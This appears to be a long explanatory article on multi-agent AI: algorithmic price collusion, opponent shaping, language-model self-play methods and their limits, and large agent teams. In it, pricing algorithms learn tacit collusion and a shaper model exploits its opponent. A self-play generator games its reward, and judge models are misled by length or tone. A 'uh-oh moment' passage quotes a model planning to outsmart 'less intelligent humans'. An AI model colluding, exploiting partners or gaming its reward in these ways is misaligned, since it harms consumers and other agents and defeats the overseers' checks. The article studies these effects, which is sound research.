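Over 1,000 sessions, the firms' profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three firms the figure was 64%, and with four, 56%. The algorithms had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

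To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm typically dropped its price by 13% in the next round, to about 1.54. The two then raised their prices again over five to seven rounds. The forced cut usually reduced the price-cutting firm's total profit, by 3–4% on average. When the algorithms gave future profits much less weight, which makes later retaliation matter less, the profit gain fell to 16%. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

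A recent replication reproduced the high prices but does not support this explanation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and saw the same drop and recovery after a price cut. But when they forced one algorithm to raise its price, the other usually responded with the same kind of price cut. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every possible starting position. This suggests that prices return to a stable pattern after any disturbance.

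They also calculated the most profitable plan against each fixed partner. A single price cut usually lost money, but the best longer plan gained an average of 17.5%. On this evidence, prices stay high because the algorithms stop experimenting before they discover how to profit from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half their sessions reached an equilibrium, with very little left to gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to which deviations each study checked. Training also explains part of it, since the best plan gained an average of 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until stable, as in the original study.

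Both studies found that the collusion was specific to the pair of algorithms that had trained together, much like a private convention in Hanabi. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but it recovered with further learning in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms with new rivals without further learning, the gap between prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%.

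A serious objection to applying the result to real markets is that the original algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle, which could mean years of losses from experimenting. Firms can train their software in a simulation first, but the conventions it learns there may fail against a real competitor. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, add that the competitors must commit to the same algorithm and settings and start at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms that algorithm. They argue that this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

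Whether pricing agents collude also depends on the algorithm they use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and cites work in which enough experimentation prevented collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes another study in which algorithms learned to price competitively when they also calculated what other prices would have earned.

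These objections weaken the case that Q-learning will form cartels, but they do not show that pricing software is harmless. *Learning to Charge More* reports that a study of petrol stations found the software raised margins only where there was more than one station. This suggests that the software affected competition, since better pricing could also have helped a station without rivals, but it does not show what the software had learned. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared algorithms with people in the same simulated market. With two firms, prices tended to rise or stay the same as algorithms replaced human sellers. With three, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

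### Shaping what the other agent learns

The pricing algorithms treated each other as part of the environment. An agent could instead treat its rival as a learner and choose actions partly to influence what the rival learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead increases

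V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

The added term is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own reward, and η sets the size of that step. The first agent can influence the step because it depends on θ₁. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that answers defection with defection makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner. The partner's next step is then towards cooperation, which also benefits the first agent. When two LOLA agents trained together, they learned tit-for-tat.

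LOLA requires information about how the other agent learns, and it accounts for only one of that agent's updates. Later methods let the shaping agent play through several of its opponent's updates and learn from the total reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in 2025, using a model with about two billion parameters. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games and was given a running count of past outcomes. The table shows the average reward per round after training.

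| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies (zero-sum) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Stag Hunt, the shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, because hunting stag together is the best outcome for both. It led the other model out of the poor equilibrium, and both gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns a higher reward than mutual cooperation. The shaper cooperated at first, then less and less, while its opponent continued to cooperate. But when the researchers changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, it taught the same kind of opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's reward rose to 2.86.

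Shaping therefore tends to produce reciprocity when both agents can influence each other, or when the shaper benefits most from a good joint outcome. It tends to produce extortion when only one agent shapes the other and can gain more by exploiting it. An extortion strategy keeps its player's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. If the multiple is 3, a fully cooperative opponent gets 1.8 points per round and the extortioner gets 3.4. The opponent still has a reason to cooperate, because mutual defection would give it only 1 point.

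The shaper in the experiment went beyond extortion, since its opponent ended up with only 0.10. Any player can guarantee itself at least 1 point per round in this game by always defecting, and at least 0 on average in Matching Pennies by choosing at random, so the opponent's losses reflect its own poor learning as well as the shaper's skill. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two moves and could not negotiate in words. A more capable learner might notice the exploitation and defect, or have more ways to manipulate a partner.

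## Does self-play work for language models?

Self-play for language models usually uses a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that learns to do them, rather than two opponents. Where a program can check the answers, this method has raised the benchmark scores of small and medium-sized models by roughly 3 to 13 points without human-written problems. But the gains tend to level off after a few rounds, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement is new ability.

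### One round of training

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model in both roles, using puzzles about short Python programs. For example, a program might sort a list of n numbers, multiply the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and add up the results. Given [4, 3, 2, 1], it returns 20. The solver may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program return 20, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

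A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that should differ from them. For the reconstruction puzzles, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a hint.
2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
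3. The solver attempts the puzzle several times.
4. The computer checks each attempt. If the solver had to find an input, any input that gives the right output counts.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer earns one for setting a puzzle of suitable difficulty.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model in both roles, and the next round begins.

The researchers supplied only one example to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged.

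*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other trained. The proposer writes questions in ordinary language, so no program can work out the answers. Instead, R-Zero treats the solver's most frequent answer to each question as correct.

The tasks seem to get harder as the solver improves. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system built on R-Zero that alternates between training the proposer for five steps and the solver for ten. The solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time it received a new batch of questions.

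### How the proposer earns its reward

Let p be the share of attempts that the solver gets right. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest reward for puzzles that are solved least often but at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved four times.

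R-Zero doesn't know which answers are right, so it uses the share s of attempts that agree on the most common answer. In the notation of *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the reward is

r = 1 − 2 · |s − ½|

R-Zero scores a question highest when half the answers to it agree, and gives it zero when they all do. It then subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.

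Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times and gets it right twice. Absolute Zero pays the proposer 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. R-Zero's payment, before any penalty, depends on what the six wrong answers look like:

| The six wrong answers | Most common answer | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | R-Zero trains the solver towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | The right one (2 of 8) | 0.75 | 0.5 | The right answer |
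| Four agree, two differ | A wrong one (4 of 8) | 0.75 | 1 | A wrong answer |
| All agree | A wrong one (6 of 8) | 0.75 | 0.5 | A wrong answer |

The middle case earns R-Zero's proposer the highest possible reward for a question that teaches the solver a mistake.

R-Zero updates both models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage equal to (reward − average reward) / standard deviation. If the checker correctly marks two of eight attempts as right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely. But if the six wrong answers agree and win the vote, each of them gets +0.58 and each right answer gets −1.73.

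When every attempt at a task gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the solver learns nothing, so it makes sense to give the proposer no reward for tasks the solver always or never solves. Absolute Zero uses a slightly different method, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of puzzle.

The proposer and solver are playing a mixed-motive game. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role earned more, the other often earned less. But both lose if the puzzle is impossible, whereas in a zero-sum version the proposer could win every time by posing impossible puzzles.

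### What the first systems gained

The main Absolute Zero experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter coding model. Its average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Among earlier models of the same size and family that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, the best scored 48.6. That model had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems.

Most of the gain was in maths, even though all the training puzzles were about code. The maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and the coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Some of the maths tests are very small. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions, the model went from two right answers to six.

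Larger coding models gained more: 5.7 points with three billion parameters, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from reinforcement learning on curated maths problems.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the proposer needs training, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. With the full method, the model's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and simply prompted the proposer, the score still reached 45.4. About four-fifths of the gain came from practising on self-made puzzles, and the rest from training the proposer to set better ones. This makes the case for co-evolution weaker than it appears from the headline result.

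R-Zero raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer four-billion-parameter model, by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues report that the eight-billion-parameter version gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds. The larger model gained less on general reasoning, whereas larger models gained more in Absolute Zero.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall score gives equal weight to the maths average and three tests of general reasoning.

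| Method | Seven maths benchmarks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 27.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 | 34.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Diverse | 52.6 | 36.7 |

### Playing against an opponent

SPIRAL is closer to the older game-playing systems. A language model plays itself at zero-sum games, such as tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, and researchers then test it on maths and reasoning. The rules decide who wins, so SPIRAL needs no proposer, vote or judge. In the table, SPIRAL scores 4.4 points higher on maths than the untrained model, although it practised on games instead of maths problems. R-Zero, which practised on maths questions, gained about two points more than SPIRAL.

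Self-play SWE-RL, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2025, applies self-play to real software. In one role, the model plants a bug in a working program and supplies tests that a correct repair must pass. In the other, it tries to fix the bug. Failed repairs can become new, more complicated bugs. A 32-billion-parameter coding model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks based on real programming tasks. It scored higher throughout training than a version trained on human-written tasks. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play training did not, so the skill carried over to a somewhat different kind of request.

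Digital Red Queen, published by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and MIT in January 2026, improves programs without changing the language model that writes and modifies them. The programs compete in Core War, a game from the 1980s in which two small programs share a computer's memory and each tries to make the other crash. In each round, the model has to produce a program that can beat all the winners of earlier rounds, an approach much like the "hall of fame" in older evolutionary experiments.

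Over many rounds, the winners became better at fighting human-written programs they had not met before. Separate runs also produced programs that behaved increasingly alike, though their code remained different. This is good evidence that a growing pool of opponents can produce generally stronger programs, but it doesn't show that a language model can become more capable this way, because the model's network never changed.

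### Why the gains level off

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero usually stopped improving after three rounds and then drifted back towards its starting score. A similar pattern occurs when a model trains on its own answers without a proposer. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and that later rounds helped little or made it worse.

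Wrong labels are part of the explanation. As the proposer finds harder questions, the solver's most common answer, which is used as the label, is less likely to be right. VentureBeat reported that 79% of R-Zero's majority answers were correct in the first round but only 63% in the third, which means more than a third of the labels were wrong by then.

The tasks also become repetitive, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within a batch. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs, and another might ask about vehicles and wheels. They share few words, but the solver needs the same pair of equations for both. The penalty also doesn't cover earlier batches, so the proposer can return to old questions that earned high rewards. Li and colleagues found that the penalty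 kept falling during training, which would suggest more varied questions, while repetition of the underlying skills rose both within and between rounds.

This loss of variety can be extreme. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer that wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row when it had no outside material.

Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. Yu and colleagues asked several recent models to write 1,000 tasks each without giving them examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, at 12.0. A set of 175 human-written tasks scored 20.0, and guiding the proposer with that whole set raised its score to 29.1.

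The proposer's reward may also be a poor measure of what is worth learning. If the solver's answers to a question split evenly, the question could be at the edge of the solver's ability or just ambiguous. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could separate some useful questions from confusing ones, but an ambiguous question can just as easily make several versions disagree.

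### Giving the proposer something to work from

R-Diverse tackles repetition by translating each question into a short program that would solve it. The chicken and vehicle questions become nearly the same program, which shows that they train the same skill. R-Diverse penalises similarity to questions from every earlier round, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 on maths, 3.5 points above R-Zero. The labels still come from a vote, and making the questions more varied doesn't correct wrong labels.

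SPADE makes larger changes. Its proposer writes a complete interactive environment in Python, including the rules, the way each action changes the situation, and the scoring. It also writes a hint. The solver then plays with and without the hint, and the difference is called the regret:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is low when the solver has already mastered an environment, because it doesn't need the hint, and when the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help. Regret has a weight of 0.4 in the proposer's reward, and the other 0.6 depends on how close the solver's success rate is to a target range of 40–60%.

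Before writing each environment, the proposer reads one of 15,000 documents on maths and science. It can also look at earlier environments that had high regret. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters, and tested it on eight benchmarks. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
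| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without memory or proposer training | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE, a fixed set of hand-made environments | 53.0 |

The documents increased variety. 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 different ones with the documents, and only four without them. Training the proposer mainly affected difficulty. The share of its physics environments that began by giving away the necessary formula fell from a quarter early in training to one in twenty by the end.

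Training the proposer also mattered much more here than in Absolute Zero. The two versions without memory differ only in whether the proposer was trained, and the one with the trained proposer scored 12.7 points higher. With the untrained proposer, the solver ended up worse than it was before training. This may be because an interactive environment is much harder to write well than a short puzzle, and a scoring error can reward the wrong behavior.

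SPADE's gains averaged 8.1 points but were uneven. They averaged about 13 points on four sets of reasoning puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games it trained on, and about three on the other four benchmarks, which cover competition maths, science and programming. In separate runs where the proposer wrote simulated software tools instead of games, the same model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use that also closely resembles the training tasks.

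Other systems tie the tasks to different outside sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver to write and answer questions that require searching for information, so the facts come from the search results. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a library of "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and programs that test whether a task is valid. The proposer gets no reward for an invalid task, so it can't easily cheat by giving a task a faulty answer key to make it look difficult. The system also repairs skills that produce bad tasks and adds new ones to the library.

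Across several models, Skill Self-Play improved scores by up to 42.9 points on tool use and up to 12.0 on logic puzzles. Some of the largest gains came from models that started with low scores. The comparison with unguided self-play is more informative than these gains, because the unguided proposer never wrote a valid logic puzzle.

### When no program can check the answer

Most work on language-model self-play has focused on maths and code. Attempts to extend it to other domains show how easily a model can exploit a weak checker.

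Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a generator to write false statements about a document and a detector to catch them. The generator received more reward when the detector missed its errors. It soon learned to write true statements instead, which the detector correctly accepted and the system rewarded as undetected falsehoods. This also damaged the detector's training, because the system labelled those true statements as false.

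The researchers added two tests. A statement had to leave out the known correct answer to the question or mention a name that was not in the document. The generator then began refusing to answer or writing something meaningless, which left out the correct answer without making a false claim, so the researchers penalised that too. With these safeguards, the small detector matched or outperformed some much larger models. But the system still needed human-labelled examples to start with and a set of questions with known answers.

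Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge. The models picked the better answer only 36–54% of the time, about as often as guessing would. With a written list of criteria, their accuracy rose to 64–84%. A model in training would still have many chances to find the judge's remaining mistakes.

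A fixed judge's standards may also become too easy to meet as the solver improves. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, therefore train one model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. The evaluator earns a reward when several reports on the same question reach similar conclusions. The reports improved on the benchmarks the researchers used, but reports can agree and still be wrong, as happened with R-Zero's votes.

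*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge on pairs of answers, assuming in advance which one is better. For example, it assumes that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, and that an answer built up from smaller steps is better than one written in a single go. J-Zero outperformed other methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It continued to improve for at least ten rounds, while the others got worse after two. This is the most encouraging result so far outside maths and code, but it depends on those assumptions, which may hold less often as the solver gets better at answering in one go.

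### New ability or old knowledge?

R-Zero gets no outside information during training, yet it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law and biology, from 37.4 to 51.5. The model cannot have learned law by answering its own maths questions, so it probably became better at using what it already knew, or at giving its answers in the expected form.

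Several other results support the view that self-play mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text:

- Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, cite experiments in which certain models improved at maths even when their rewards had little to do with whether the answer was right. In another, training on a single problem worked about as well as training on 7,500.
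- Absolute Zero brought the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B to 46.8. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the same model scores 46.7, so self-play did about as well as ordinary further training.
- In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems with the base models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when they had a large number of attempts.

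There is also evidence on the other side. Absolute Zero does receive new information, because running a program can produce an answer that the model could not have worked out. Its maths gain is also hard to explain as a general effect of reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in maths, while two other models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and trained on 22,000 curated coding problems gained only 3.6 and 4.6. SPADE started from a model that already had instruction training, so better answer formatting probably explains little of its improvement. It also beat training on environments written by GPT-5.5, a far stronger model.

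None of this settles the question. Absolute Zero's puzzles may have been better at getting the model to reason at length, which it could already do to some extent. Liu and colleagues themselves say that SPADE's proposer cannot write environments more complex than its base model can express. A more direct test would give the original and trained models hundreds of attempts at the same hard problems and look for any that only the trained model can solve. The benchmark scores for these systems mostly measure success on a single attempt, or the average over several, and can rise even if the original model could solve all the same problems given enough attempts.

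For systems that rely on votes, the more convincing explanation is that training brings out ability the model already had, because a vote can only favor answers the model already gives. Systems that run code or read new documents could in principle go further, but their results don't yet show how far they have gone. Bringing out hidden ability is still useful, but it suggests a lower ceiling than AlphaZero had, since AlphaZero's skill came almost entirely from its own games.

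### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues noticed disturbing text in the reasoning of one model, Llama-3.1-8B trained with Absolute Zero. In the example they printed, from step 132 of training, the model wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need human oversight.

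The instructions explain much of it. They called for a puzzle that required deep reasoning, described it as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and listed difficulty among the criteria, so the proposer was nearly being told to outsmart whoever had to solve the puzzle. The model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself, but it settled on a plan for a hard puzzle, and Zhao and colleagues don't report any harmful action.

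One sample shows that a model can write such things during this kind of training, but not how often that happens or whether self-play was the cause. Zhao and colleagues report several cases, all from the Llama model, but give no count and no comparison with the same model before training. Running the original Llama on the same instructions a few thousand times would take little compute and would show whether training had made any difference.

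## How much do today's strongest systems owe to many agents?

Most self-play experiments with language models use small or medium-sized models, but some of the most striking results of 2026 came from much stronger models working in teams. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the flow of fluids, and Anthropic used dozens to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In both cases, many copies of a model divided the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about how these teams worked, but very little about whether the companies train models in groups.

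A team of agents doesn't need special training. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a feature in which one agent plans research and creates subagents that search for information in parallel. A developer can build something similar from a finished model by writing instructions and a harness, the software that connects the agents to their tools and to each other.

Anthropic is also hiring people to train models for teamwork. Its job listing *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent* describes training Claude to be effective and safe in large groups as "a challenging new area of reinforcement learning". One sample project is to build environments that train groups of Claudes to solve problems together. An earlier version, *Research Engineer, Agents*, put more weight on harnesses and fine-tuning. The listings show what Anthropic wants to do, but not whether such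 training has worked or which models it has affected.

### Training a coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes in detail how a model learned to split up a task, create subagents and combine their results.

The most direct approach would be to train the coordinator and the subagents together and reward all of them when the final answer is right, but this would make it hard to tell which agents deserve the credit. Suppose a coordinator must find out which of three inventors was born first, and sends one subagent to look up each inventor. If one subagent returns a wrong year that makes the final answer wrong, the whole team scores 0, and training discourages the two subagents that were right. If the wrong year doesn't change the answer, the team scores 1 and training reinforces the mistake. Repeating the task with one subagent's answer replaced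 would isolate that subagent's contribution, but a team of 100 would need 100 extra runs per task. The subagents would also change as they learned, so instructions that worked early in training might stop working later.

Moonshot avoided these problems by training only the coordinator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treats their answers as information from the environment, much like search results. PSRO similarly fixes a learner's opponents. The disadvantage is that the subagents cannot learn to work better with the coordinator.

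During training, the coordinator's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf measures how well the team did the task. The coordinator also earns r_parallel for creating subagents, because otherwise it may settle into doing everything itself. But it could collect that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, much like the reward for standing and walking in the sumo experiments, so by the end only r_perf counts.

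Moonshot also limits how many steps the team can take, counting only the coordinator's steps and those of the slowest subagent in each batch. If the coordinator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the batch counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce the count to 1 + 18 = 19. The limit therefore favors dividing work evenly, and extra subagents help little unless they shorten the longest job.

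The table compares one agent with a team on tests of online research. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find, and in WideSearch, they must collect many pieces of information. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as reproduced on the wiki jc-aiwiki.

| Model | Test | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
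| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot's own test for teams | 41.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | BrowseComp | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | BrowseComp | 88.0 | 93.3 |

Kimi gained 17.8 points on BrowseComp by using a team of agents, but much of this may come from getting around the limit on how much text a model can work with at once. Each subagent does its own reading and returns only what matters, which leaves the coordinator more room. When Moonshot let a single agent discard its history as it filled up, the agent scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the team. The team did save time, though, reaching a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent.

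These comparisons don't separate the benefit of training the coordinator from the benefit of having more agents. To separate them, Moonshot would need to test the same subagents under a coordinator that had not been trained for the role. The company has continued to use the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says the later Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 subagents.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

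The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

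OpenAI had set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and on some easier problems. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that some do not. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

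Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas, and shared them with the other groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need about 41 years to write that many tokens. Running many agents in parallel made the work possible in days, and sharing ideas between groups may have helped too.

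But the model had also improved. OpenAI had been training a much stronger model since August 28, and launched the project partly because of that model's benchmark results. It switched the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI does not report in its account how a smaller team of agents, or 10,000 copies of an older model, would have done. It also doesn't mention training the agents as a group or using their work on the problem to train the model.

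### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem twice

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic wanted a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This task suits a team of agents because they can prove different parts at the same time and the computer can check each part.

Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents can use it to see which statements to prove next. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse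 earlier work.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November. This time one agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
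| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional instructions from a researcher | A shared database and automatic reminders of the time left |

The early failures are good evidence that coordination software matters, since Anthropic credits the change of platform for the eventual success. The November run suggests that a stronger model can manage with simpler software and no guidance from a researcher. The run is a poor test of team size, though, because the model was newer and Anthropic gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved.

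Large teams also run into ordinary computing limits. When 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the November run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

Neither run shows whether training in groups helped. Anthropic describes the September model only as a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

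### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August experiment that compared coordinating agents with independent ones. The coordinating team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents received the same instructions and shared a forum, where they could plan their work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Each independent agent searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to it.

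With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents.

But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the cost per flaw similar for the team and the independent agents. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have done better, although they might all have searched the same places.

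The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to beat independent searching in future. For now, the two methods complement each other. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The model probably mattered too, since a coordinating team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

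### Building a game

An agent can find a flaw even if its teammates find nothing, but programmers on a large project depend on each other's code. To test this kind of teamwork, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code.

The games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic tried telling the agents to form their own teams, suggesting roles such as artistic direction and play-testing, and appointing one agent as CEO, but the choice made little difference.

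Anthropic tracked the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version, and how far they worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p. The agent's code-sharing score is the average of 1 − p over its files, weighted by p. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another would score

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25

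In the 80-agent teams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also sharing a good deal of code, but its games were still poor. Anthropic doesn't say why Sonnet 5 coordinated better. The cause may have been training for teamwork or something else.

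Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, which limits what a larger team can add. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name.

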